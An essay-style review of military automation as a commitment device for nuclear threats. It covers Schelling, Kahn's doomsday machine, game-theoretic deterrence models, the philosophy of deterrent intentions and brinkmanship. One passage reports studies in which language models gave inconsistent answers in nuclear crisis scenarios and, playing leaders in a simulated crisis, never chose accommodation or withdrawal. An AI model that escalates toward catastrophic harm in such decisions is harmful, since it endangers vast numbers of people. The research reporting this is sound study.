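# Military autonomy as a credible commitment device

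## What makes a threat credible, and where do machines come in?

States sometimes threaten to do things that they would later have good reason not to do. A nuclear power that promises to answer the invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons risks its own destruction if it keeps the promise, and its adversary knows this. One proposed remedy is to build a system that detects the forbidden act and launches the response by itself, and to make sure the adversary knows about it. Military autonomy then serves as a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises the option of backing down later.

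The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who in the 1950s and 1960s applied game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to nuclear strategy. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, made it famous as the "doomsday machine". The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, and progress in artificial intelligence has revived the debate. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that leaders try hard to avoid such devices because they fear being dragged into the wrong war.

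### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by threatening that the action will bring a cost ("punishment") or fail ("denial"). Compellence means using a threat to persuade an adversary to do something, or to undo something. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, because he only has to sit there and the other driver decides whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, since he must go so fast that he can no longer stop in time and only the other driver can prevent the collision.

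A deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline. A trip-wire also marks the line that the adversary must not cross, whereas a demand to "go back" leaves open how far. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) adds that a state that yields to compellence does so publicly, an embarrassment leaders usually want to avoid. For these reasons, automatic devices such as minefields, which do nothing until somebody walks into them, suit deterrence better than compellence.

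A threat is credible when its target thinks the threatener is likely enough to carry it out, and how likely that must be depends on what the target stands to gain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for the two men's prize in economics, works through this for two countries that dispute a piece of land. With illustrative numbers added to its example, war is worth 0 to each country, losing the land without a fight is worth 1, a negotiated division is worth 3, and taking all the land unopposed is worth 4. If seizing the land leads to war with probability *p*, a country that seizes it can expect 4 × (1 − *p*). This is less than the 3 from negotiating whenever *p* is above one in four, so a threat can deter without being certain to be carried out.

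The target must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" does not stop anyone who expects to be shot anyway. Schelling complained that strategists tend to forget this half of a threat. An automatic weapon prone to firing by mistake undermines this assurance because the target could be attacked even if it complies.

### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

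Suppose the rival in the land dispute ignores the threat and moves in. The country that made the threat must then choose between losing the land, worth 1, and war, worth 0. It prefers to lose the land, because deterrence has already failed and carrying out the threat would only add to the loss. The rival can work this out beforehand, so the threat does not deter it. The game theorist Reinhard Selten, drawing on Schelling's analysis, later developed a formal test, "subgame perfection", which rules out predictions that rest on threats nobody would choose to carry out when the time came.

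Nuclear threats are much easier to make than to carry out. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike. When two adversaries both have this capability, each can do unacceptable damage to the other however the war begins, which is called mutually assured destruction. Starting a nuclear war against such an opponent, or widening a conventional war into a nuclear one, is then close to suicide. The United States faced this problem in 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation" even against minor attacks on allies. Schelling was among those who doubted the policy. As Reiter summarises the objection, it left America to choose between suicide and surrender, and the Soviet Union could guess that America would choose surrender.

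Some threats are harder to make credible than others. Schelling remarked that nobody doubts that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether America would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France. People expect a country to defend its own territory without reconsidering whether it is worthwhile. Threats on behalf of allies are harder to believe, and threats in support of conquest are the hardest. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for much beyond self-defence. Even the threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack on the homeland is open to doubt, because a leader whose cities are already in ruins brings nobody back by destroying someone else's. Most people still believe that threat, perhaps because they do not expect a leader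 in that position to be calculating.

### Commitment devices

A firm's owners may use this remedy in bargaining by sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate. If the manager cannot agree to more than a fixed price, the other side gains nothing by holding out for more. The standard military example is the general who burns the bridge behind his own troops. An enemy who expected them to run must now plan for soldiers who cannot retreat. In each case, one party gains by limiting its own options because the other party adjusts its behavior in response.

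A device that mobilises the threatened country's army if, and only if, the rival mobilises solves the land dispute in the same way. The rival must now choose between war, worth 0, and negotiation, worth 3, so it does not mobilise and the device never has to act. But the rival must see and understand the device before deciding whether to mobilise, and the device must be hard to undo. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that commitments that are easy to reverse win few concessions, but that two parties who both commit irreversibly to incompatible positions can end up in the conflict each hoped to avoid.

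Political scientists usually classify such measures as tying hands or sinking costs, a distinction from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997). Tying hands means signalling resolve through an act that makes backing down later costly or impossible. Fearon's main case was the public threat, which exposes a leader to "audience costs", the domestic political damage from not following through. Sinking costs means taking an action that is costly from the start, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) breaks this distinction into timing and conditionality. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens next, but incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only if it is challenged and backs down.

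The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves generally both sink costs and tie hands. An example is an automatic retaliation system, which, once switched on, can launch a response without a further human decision. The money spent on building it is a sunk cost, which may show that the state cares about the issue but doesn't change its later choice about whether to retaliate. The state ties its hands only when it switches the system on with no practical way of switching it off.

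In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon called it a puzzle that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case. Reiter thinks leaders would instead rather sink costs, which strengthens a threat somewhat and still lets them back down.

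### Who or what holds the final decision

A state can move the decision to retaliate away from its leader by degrees.

| Where the final decision rests | What happens after an attack | What can still prevent the response |
|---|---|---|
| A national leader | Staff report the attack and the leader chooses | The leader's judgment |
| An officer with pre-delegated authority | The officer may use weapons without asking the capital | The officer's judgment, or a countermanding order that arrives in time |
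| A person at the end of a semi-automatic system | Machines detect the attack, transmit warnings or transfer authority, and a person gives the last command | That person's judgment |
| A fully automatic system | The trigger condition, an observable event fixed in advance, sets off the launch | An override, if the designers included one |

Pre-delegation, or giving subordinates advance authority to use weapons, can serve as a commitment device without any machinery. Schelling read the 1964 proposals to give American theatre commanders authority over nuclear weapons partly in this way, because they would replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least appear to the enemy to do so. He also cited a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise if there was an armed attack, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop issued in the government's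 name as false. Much like a computer program, the directive fixed the officers' response in advance. Schelling thought its main purpose was discipline and morale, with credibility as a possible by-product.

Semi-automatic systems, which by most accounts include Perimeter, keep a person at the final step. Engineers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must act before the system can respond, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. In both arrangements someone can call off the response, which weakens the commitment. In practice, the person may have less influence than this suggests. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The crews had the final say over firing but trusted the system's mistaken signals.

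No state is known to have handed the decision to use nuclear weapons entirely to machines. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no government, including those of the Soviet Union and Russia, has given a computer the ability to start a war independently of human decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, say Russia has made no such pledge. The two papers may use different standards for what counts as a pledge.

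### Three reasons to automate

Credibility is only one reason a state might automate retaliation, and writers on the subject often conflate it with two others.

A state automates for credibility when its adversary doubts its will to carry out a threat. The weapons would work and the leader would be alive to use them, but the adversary expects the leader to back down. Automation helps here only because it takes the leader out of the decision.

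A leader may be resolved to retaliate but lack the means to do so after an attack. A state that fears a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut it off from its forces, may want a system that can pass on or execute the order to retaliate when nobody in the capital is left to give it. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of their second-strike capability to accept the most risk from automation, while a state as secure as the United States has less to gain from it.

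Speed is another reason to automate. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between warning and impact, and software can process data and pass on orders faster than a staff can. The need for speed overlaps with the need for survival when the worry is that an attack will destroy the command system before anyone reacts. But a ship's defences against incoming missiles must be fast even if no one is trying to kill the head of government.

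One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the system would still serve its purpose if the state kept it secret. A secret system could still retaliate after a decapitation strike or react in time, but it could not make a threat more credible, because an adversary cannot take account of a commitment it doesn't know about. The motives also differ in whether there are alternatives to automation. Submarines and hardened silos protect a retaliatory force, and better sensors give leaders more time, while leaving the decision to a human. None of these helps a leader whose adversary thinks the threat is a bluff.

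A single system can serve several purposes, and governments may not be candid about which ones they had in mind. Horowitz and colleagues allow for the credibility motive when they write that states may automate launch procedures, or threaten to, because they believe this gives them a coercive advantage. They also mention a fourth motive, which is that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them.

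### Fixed rules and learned software

An automatic commitment does not require artificial intelligence in the current sense. A trip-wire connected to an explosive meets the definition, and a computer that follows hand-written if-then rules is a more elaborate version of the same device. Militaries have used rule-based software in nuclear operations for decades. Such software performs poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee, but the argument for automatic commitments depends on its rigidity. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the irrationality or ruinous consequences of using nuclear weapons will not deter a computer unless somebody has programmed it to take them into account.

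Machine learning makes the proviso harder to meet. A learned system picks up patterns from training data instead of following rules that a person wrote, so nobody can simply look up what will trigger it. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode could signal determination. He also warns that neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, are opaque, which makes their behaviour hard to predict in a given situation.

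Large language models, which are trained on human writing, show how far a learned system can be from a fixed rule. Jensen and colleagues gave eight of them nuclear crisis scenarios with five possible responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, and put every prompt to each model five times. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. Some of that variation came from the test, which shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that adds randomness to the output. An operator could remove that randomness, but the answers also depended on which country the model was advising and, for some models, on a few sentences of framing, and those effects are harder to remove.

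*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a simulation in which three language models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Their behavior fitted Schelling's ideas about commitment in some respects, and none of them ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Such models are still not quite ideal for making an unbending threat, because a model that reasons about threats decides afresh each time whether and how to respond, while a commitment device is meant to settle that beforehand.

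A designer could combine the two kinds of software, using a learned model to recognise an attack and a fixed rule to launch the response. The response would then follow automatically once the model detected an attack, but the adversary would still have to guess what the model would classify as one.

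## How would automatic retaliation make a threat credible?

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, imagined a $10 billion device that could destroy the earth, the most extreme form of automatic threat. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and again that autumn in an essay for *Arms Control*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, out of the enemy's reach, and a computer would link it to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off.

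Kahn did not want anyone to build the Doomsday Machine. *Air Force Magazine*, which reprinted the passage from his book as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), explains it as a caricature of the orthodox view of the time, in which any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total. Kahn listed six properties that a deterrent should have, and thought the machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on five of them.

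| Property | How Kahn judged the machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Nobody could devise anything worse |
| Inexorable | An attack could hardly disable it, because the trigger signal outruns the blast wave, and no human being is left to lose resolve out of pity or fear |
| Persuasive | Even simple-minded people would understand what it does |
| Cheap | It would probably cost less than existing forces |
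| Not accident-prone | Its few buttons and simple design make an accident less likely than with scattered submarines, missiles and bombers, though still too likely to accept |
| Controllable | Nobody can intervene once deterrence fails |

Kahn rejected the machine on the basis of the last property. Even if deterrence was unlikely to fail, he thought the consequences of failure had to be considered, and the machine would then kill too many people "and kill them too automatically". Giving a human control of the trigger would not make it acceptable, since no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He believed that most decision-makers would rather surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. He wrote in Daedalus that in two years of briefings almost everyone rejected the device except some scientists and engineers,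 who had focused on making deterrence as effective as possible and ignored everything else. Daniel Ellsberg, who also worked at RAND, recalls in an essay carried by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or ever would.

Kahn then applied the argument to ordinary nuclear forces, asking how many lives it is acceptable to risk to prevent a surprise attack if three billion is too many. He thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths, partly because they regarded the possibility as remote, but would not knowingly buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion. They would prefer a weaker deterrent that did less damage when it failed.

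Kahn also considered using the machine against provocations short of an all-out attack. The United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" of forbidden acts and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect a violation. He called this the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. He expected the Soviet Union to quickly publish a rival code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine. He also did not think anyone could define lesser provocations clearly enough, so the first disagreement about what the code meant would end the world.

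### Throwing away the steering wheel

The later argument for automation takes the idea of inexorability from Kahn. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his work, reproduces a passage in which he describes the weakness of human retaliation: once the President's anger cools, revenge may make less sense than making the best of a bad situation.

Kahn illustrated the remedy with the game of chicken, which he took from Bertrand Russell. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the one who swerves loses. A driver's best strategy is to commit irrevocably to going straight and to convince the other driver of this. Kahn called this "the rationality of irrationality", because it can be rational to commit to an act that would be irrational to carry out.

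The usual illustration of Schelling's theory of commitment is a driver in a game of chicken who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see it. Only the other driver can then prevent the crash. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) summarizes Schelling's argument that someone trying to deter another person may gain from being irrational, lacking relevant information, or having fewer options. Throwing away the wheel is an example of having fewer options, and it is more reliable than a reputation for irrationality because the driver cannot swerve even if he comes to his senses at the last moment.

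Leaders can also limit their control over events by delegating launch authority to officers, staking their reputations on public threats or putting missiles on hair-trigger alert. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that, barring a malfunction, each of these still requires somebody to decide to launch, and the adversary may doubt that anyone will. The title character of *Dr. Strangelove* explains that the doomsday machine is credible because of its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". Reiter makes the same argument. He calls giving a computer the power to implement a commitment perhaps the most extreme way of tying hands, and writes that it solves the credibility problem because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

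Automatic retaliation may not fully solve the credibility problem, because people still have to design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, choose not to use it. Even an adversary who no longer doubts that the leader would fire may doubt that the leader has switched the system on.

### The argument as a game

A simple game shows how much the machine adds to deterrence and what it needs in order to work. A challenger is deciding whether to attack something that the defender values but would not choose to fight a nuclear war over. If the challenger holds back, both sides get 0. If it attacks and the defender yields, the challenger gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If it attacks and the defender retaliates, each loses 100.

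Backward induction means solving a game from its last move, because earlier choices depend on what will follow. When a person decides whether to retaliate, the last move is the defender's choice after an attack. The defender's payoff is −10 if it yields and −100 if it retaliates, so it yields. The challenger foresees this and attacks, since attacking gives it 10 and holding back gives it 0.

With automatic retaliation, the defender has no choice to make after an attack, so an attack leads to (−100, −100). The challenger prefers 0 to −100 and does not attack, which leaves both sides at 0. A defender who can choose beforehand whether to install the machine will therefore install it, because doing so raises the defender's payoff from −10 to 0.

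Automatic retaliation removes the defender's chance to yield, which the defender would have preferred to fighting. It doesn't make war less harmful to the defender or the defender any braver. The threat passes Selten's test because nobody has to choose to carry it out.

The same numbers give a rough measure of Kahn's objection. Suppose deterrence fails with probability *f*, for whatever reason. With the machine, the defender can expect to lose 100 × *f*, which is better than a certain loss of 10 only if *f* is below one in ten. If a doomsday device replaces the retaliation and raises the defender's loss to 10,000, *f* must be below one in a thousand. The bigger threat deters no better in this game, because the prospect of losing 100 was already enough to stop the challenger.

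The happy result at (0, 0) depends on four assumptions:

- The challenger sees the machine before it decides. If it does not, it expects the defender to yield, attacks, and starts a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Strangelove complains of exactly this when he learns that the Soviet Union has not yet announced its machine, the point of which, in a line that the Future of Life Institute quotes, is "lost if you keep it a secret".
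- The defender cannot cancel the response. A defender with a working off switch would use it after an attack, because losing 10 is still better than losing 100. A challenger who knows about the switch attacks just as if a person were deciding.
- The machine never errs. A false alarm costs both sides 100 although the challenger did nothing. Occasional failures to fire matter less, since any chance of retaliation above one in eleven makes the attack a losing bet.
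- The adversary calculates. In the film the attack is the work of a rogue American commander, whom a threat against governments does not reach.

The game also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an attack. Kahn's criminal code shows that this assumption becomes unrealistic as soon as the forbidden act is anything less obvious than nuclear explosions on a country's own soil.

### Can it be rational to bind oneself to an irrational act?

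A defender might try to commit without a machine, by sincerely resolving to retaliate. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational person can form such a resolution, and their dispute helps to show what a machine adds.

Kavka described a "special deterrent situation," in which a nation can probably prevent an enormous and unjust harm only by intending to inflict a comparable or smaller harm on innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the harm. But if it failed, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill millions of civilians and might end the human race. Because the nation could otherwise just bluff, Kavka supposed that leaks or espionage would probably expose a bluff. He admitted that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations would fit his definition, but he noted that Kahn and others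 had said nuclear deterrence works only if the nation truly means to retaliate.

Kavka argued that in such a situation it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He replied that the principle suits ordinary intentions, which matter mainly because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention affects the adversary's behaviour directly, and if it succeeds, the retaliation never takes place. The defender may want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate at all.

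After showing that the defender ought to form this intention, Kavka argued that a rational and moral defender cannot form it. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against an act, and knows they will still hold when the time comes, cannot rationally intend to perform it. Making a pledge might create some disposition to retaliate, but not a rational intention, because the disposition would not be based on reasons for retaliating. Kavka called the good defender "a captive in the prison of his own virtue" and suggested that it could be right for such a person to try to corrupt himself.

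Kavka later restated the problem without bombs. In his toxin puzzle, a person will win a million dollars if they intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that causes pain but no lasting harm. They win the money for the intention alone, whether or not they drink. By tomorrow afternoon, they will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to. They know this tonight, so they apparently cannot form the intention or win the money. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* lays out this argument and notes that its conclusion fits badly with the intuition that, for a million dollars, one surely could form the intention.

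The difficulty does not depend on morality. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon argues that rational agents cannot intend to retaliate if they care most about survival and more destruction would lower their chances of surviving. Kroon also assumes that a rational agent cannot have senseless revenge as a goal. The argument therefore does not apply to a leader who wants revenge for its own sake, since retaliation would not seem irrational to that leader.

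David Gauthier rejected this line of thought in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He held that threatening and, if necessary, retaliating should be assessed as a single policy. In the game above, an adversary who can detect a sincere intention to retaliate will hold back, so having the intention is worth 10 to the defender. Gauthier argued that if forming the intention is rational, then acting on it is rational too, even after deterrence has failed and retaliation means losing 100 instead of 10. On this view, the retaliator is carrying out a policy that was the best one available and has no new decision to make.

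Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) agrees with Gauthier that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis treat threat and use as separate questions, so a good reason to threaten is not a reason to fire. Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) adds that there may be independent reasons not to form a deterrent intention. Forming one may be too risky, unlikely to succeed, or damaging to relations with the other side, and there may be better means of dissuasion.

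In *Optimal Deterrence*, the game theorists Brams and Kilgour reply that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only when earlier commitments guarantee that the retaliator will carry out the threat. The benefits he counts come from the adversary's belief that retaliation is certain, and resolve alone cannot make it certain. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier partly departs from his earlier position by asking whether a person who carries out an intention ends up better off than if he had never formed it. A farmer who promised to help a neighbour in return for help with his own harvest passes this test, since without the promise he would have had no help. A defender whose threat has failed does not pass, because he loses 100 by retaliating and would have lost only 10 if he had never made the threat.

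An automatic system avoids most of this dispute. The defender only has to switch it on, at a time when the reasons favour doing so. Kavka's rational agent no longer has to intend a later act of retaliation, and Gauthier's critics can accept the commitment without accepting that retaliation would be rational. Switching on a system that will do something terrible is strange, but it isn't inconsistent. The puzzle returns if someone can stop the response, because a leader with an override has to decide whether to use it, and deciding not to amounts to deciding to retaliate.

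Automation makes the moral problem worse. Kavka limited his argument to cases with at most a small risk of committing the evil act. A defender who sincerely intends to retaliate may still relent when the missiles land, which could save a great many lives, but automatic retaliation is designed to remove that possibility. Lewis's reasons against forming a deterrent intention also apply to building a machine, and his worry about risk applies with more force. Automation therefore shows how a rational agent could bind itself, as the philosophers had asked, but it doesn't resolve Kahn's question of what happens when the bound agent is wrong.

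### Why the same device can serve an aggressor

The defender in this game can be the aggressor, because the machine protects whatever situation exists when someone switches it on. Suppose a state occupies its neighbour's land and then activates a system that will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. The neighbour's allies are in the challenger's position. If a person controlled the launch, the allies could expect the occupier to give up the land rather than choose a suicidal war. With the machine running, intervention leads to a payoff of −100, so they stay out.

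Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland while making an automated threat against NATO. They contrast this with the Soviet Perimeter system, which they consider fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. Their surveys of British politicians and citizens offer modest and uneven support for the argument about offensive use.

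In 1960 Kahn thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would not build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were broadly content with the world as it was. A desperate or ambitious state, such as the Germany of 1933, might build one. He thought its leaders were unlikely to simply threaten to destroy the world unless they got their way, though he described a slower kind of blackmail in which they cooled the earth by five degrees a year through a process that only they could reverse. More probably, they would use the machine to protect themselves from all-out attack. They could then be as aggressive as they pleased towards their neighbours and threaten to destroy two or three cities of any country that interfered.

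In principle, automation helps the aggressor more than the defender, because threats made in support of conquest are the least credible on their own. A computer following a fixed rule would carry out a threat over Estonia as automatically as one over Moscow, regardless of whether the territory was worth a nuclear war.

A leader still has to make the comparison when deciding whether to switch the system on. The allies may reasonably doubt that anyone would stake a whole country on a machine for a small conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that whether others believe in the machine will depend on the stakes, the country's technical ability and its leaders' appetite for risk. In the later article they add that a government losing a war and gambling to save itself would be easier to believe. They also expect the threatened countries to respond by spending more on their militaries and holding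 more firmly to their own nuclear weapons, but this would happen after the crisis, when the aggressor may already have what it wanted. Kahn was less pessimistic about the crisis itself, and thought the West would probably take desperate measures before giving in to a Soviet attempt at doomsday blackmail.

The aggressor can use the threat as deterrence only if it takes the territory and activates the machine before outside forces become involved. If allied troops are already fighting there, the aggressor has to make them leave, which is compellence, so the machine needs a deadline as well as a trip-wire. The allies can then stay and force the aggressor either to let the deadline destroy both sides or to show that it can switch the machine off after all.

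## Is certain retaliation better than a deliberately created risk of war?

A leader who cannot credibly promise to start a suicidal war may still be able to take steps that could lead to one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition). The state takes a step, such as a naval blockade, after which events may escalate even if nobody wants them to. It doesn't have to say that it will launch. Brinkmanship means pressuring an adversary by raising this shared risk, which neither side fully controls.

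*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) builds on Schelling's analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Nobody believes a climber who threatens to push the other off, because both would fall. But either climber can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and whoever can tolerate less risk will give in. A limited war can serve the same purpose. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy wrote to NATO's supreme commander that the Soviets would not find the nuclear deterrent credible unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, with all the risks of escalation.

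### How much risk is enough?

In the game from the previous section, the challenger gains 10 from an unopposed attack and gets 0 if it holds back. Let *C* be what a war costs each side, and *p* the chance that an attack leads to war. Attacking is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − *C* × *p* to the challenger. This is negative, so the challenger holds back, whenever

*p* > 10 / (10 + *C*).

The worse a war would be, the smaller the risk of war needed to deter the challenger. The table also shows the defender's expected loss if the challenger misjudges the situation and attacks anyway. The defender loses 10 if it gives way and *C* if there is a war.

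| Cost of war (*C*) | Risk needed to deter | Defender's expected loss after an attack, at that risk | Defender's loss after an attack, if retaliation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 18 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 10,000 |

Certain retaliation makes the risk of war after an attack eleven times what deterrence needs in the top row and about a thousand times in the bottom row. The excess does no harm unless the challenger attacks. If it does, the defender with the machine loses everything the war can destroy, while a defender that relied on a small risk can expect to lose about 20 however terrible the war would be. That figure stays the same because a worse war needs a proportionally smaller risk to deter the challenger. Schelling complained that people who asked whether a trip-wire "works" were "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated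 range of probabilities".

Certain retaliation does have two advantages. First, it leaves room for the defender to misjudge how much the challenger values the prize. If the prize is worth 50 to the challenger and war costs 100, the risk needed to deter rises to 50/150, or 33%, and a defender who created only a 10% risk will be attacked. Second, certain retaliation can deter even a challenger who doubts the threat. With a prize worth 10 and *C* at 100, a one-in-ten chance that the doomsday machine is real should be enough to deter the challenger. A threat that carries only a 10% risk of war deters the same challenger only if the challenger is at least 91% sure that the risk is real.

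So the better choice depends on which mistake is more likely. A defender facing a sceptical challenger, or one whose appetite it can't judge, has some reason to prefer certain retaliation. A defender that worries about blunders should prefer the small risk, which will probably fail more often but is still worth threatening at a higher failure rate. With *C* at 100 and the risk at the deterring level, making the threat beats conceding the prize outright as long as deterrence fails less than 55% of the time, whereas the limit for a machine that is certain to retaliate is 10%.

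Both options depend on the adversary judging the danger roughly correctly. Seibt (2026), writing about Taiwan for the US Army War College's *War Room*, suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might make deterrence hold there, but calls the strategy precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions.

### Who backs down?

In the formula, the defender sets the risk once, but in a real crisis both sides can raise it. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) describes a crisis as a kind of auction in which states bid up the risk of disaster. At every stage, a state can quit or hang on a little longer, hoping its adversary will find the situation too dangerous. The crisis ends when one of them backs down or events spiral out of control.

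Powell defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept in order to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and the loss from giving in, and falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse. In the running example, where war means a loss of 100, the challenger will accept a risk of up to 10/110, or 9.1%, so the deterrence threshold is the challenger's resolve. The defender keeps what it has if it prevails and loses 10 if it yields, so it will accept a risk of up to 10/100, or 10%, which makes it slightly more resolved than the challenger.

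If both sides know this, there is no crisis. The challenger can see that it would eventually have to quit, so it quits at the start rather than run a risk of war for nothing. The same holds when neither side knows the exact numbers but both know who is more resolved. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises occur only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. Suppose the challenger thinks the defender would lose only 5 by giving way. It then puts the defender's resolve at 5%, expects to outlast the defender, and may push the risk almost to 9.1% before finding out it was wrong.

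An automatic system that its owner cannot stop would raise the owner's effective resolve to 100%. If the challenger believed in it, the system would remove the uncertainty that produces crises in which each side expects the other to give in. A state that relies on brinkmanship has to accept that uncertainty and the occasional crisis.

Critics have sometimes taken the theory to predict that leaders will be eager to run risks, and cited leaders' caution as evidence against it. Powell replies that states can be very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leading officials thought nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

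By this definition of resolve, anything that makes war less destructive for one side raises the risk of war that side will accept. If missile defences halved the challenger's losses from war, from 100 to 50, it would accept a risk of up to 17%. Powell argues that an American missile shield would make a hostile state more likely to back down, but that unless the shield were extremely effective, it would also raise the chance of a nuclear strike on the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder. A Stanton Foundation research memo argues similarly that a state with nuclear superiority has more "effective resolve" and will hold out longer. Pauly and McDermott respond using the climbers analogy, in which a climber who draws a knife to cut the rope may find the blade too blunt or provoke the other into acting first.

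Standard brinkmanship models had left out conventional military strength. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added a trade-off in which bringing more force to a dispute also brings more risk. In that model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) starts from the same dilemma and argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary with limited conventional operations, if these can succeed while staying below the level of escalation it wants to avoid. A state with such options may not need to commit to certain retaliation or create much risk of war.

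### Where does the chance come from?

Schelling wrote that the uncertain element "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". Pauly and McDermott object that in a nuclear crisis it usually doesn't. Accidents can happen, but a leader must still decide to launch unless somebody has built a doomsday machine beforehand, and if launching is irrational before the accident, it is generally irrational afterwards. Powell raised a version of this problem in 1985, writing that if the final irrational act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

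Accidents during the Cuban missile crisis did not automatically lead to war. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Radars that the United States had hastily turned to face south gave false warnings of attack. Leaders on both sides could still choose how to respond, and chose not to escalate. Pauly and McDermott therefore think the brink of war is like a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on one, perhaps injured, and still has to decide whether to climb back up.

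They keep Schelling's conclusion but move the source of the chance into the people making the decisions. They describe three mechanisms:

- **Accidents.** Leaders can make these more likely by mobilising forces, moving them close to the enemy or loosening control over weapons. An accident then confronts someone with a decision that they may make badly.
- **Self-control.** A leader may panic, want revenge or misread a false alarm. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear has the opposite effect.
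- **Control of others.** An officer with pre-delegated authority may fire, or an adversary may escalate because somebody has crossed a red line without knowing it was there.

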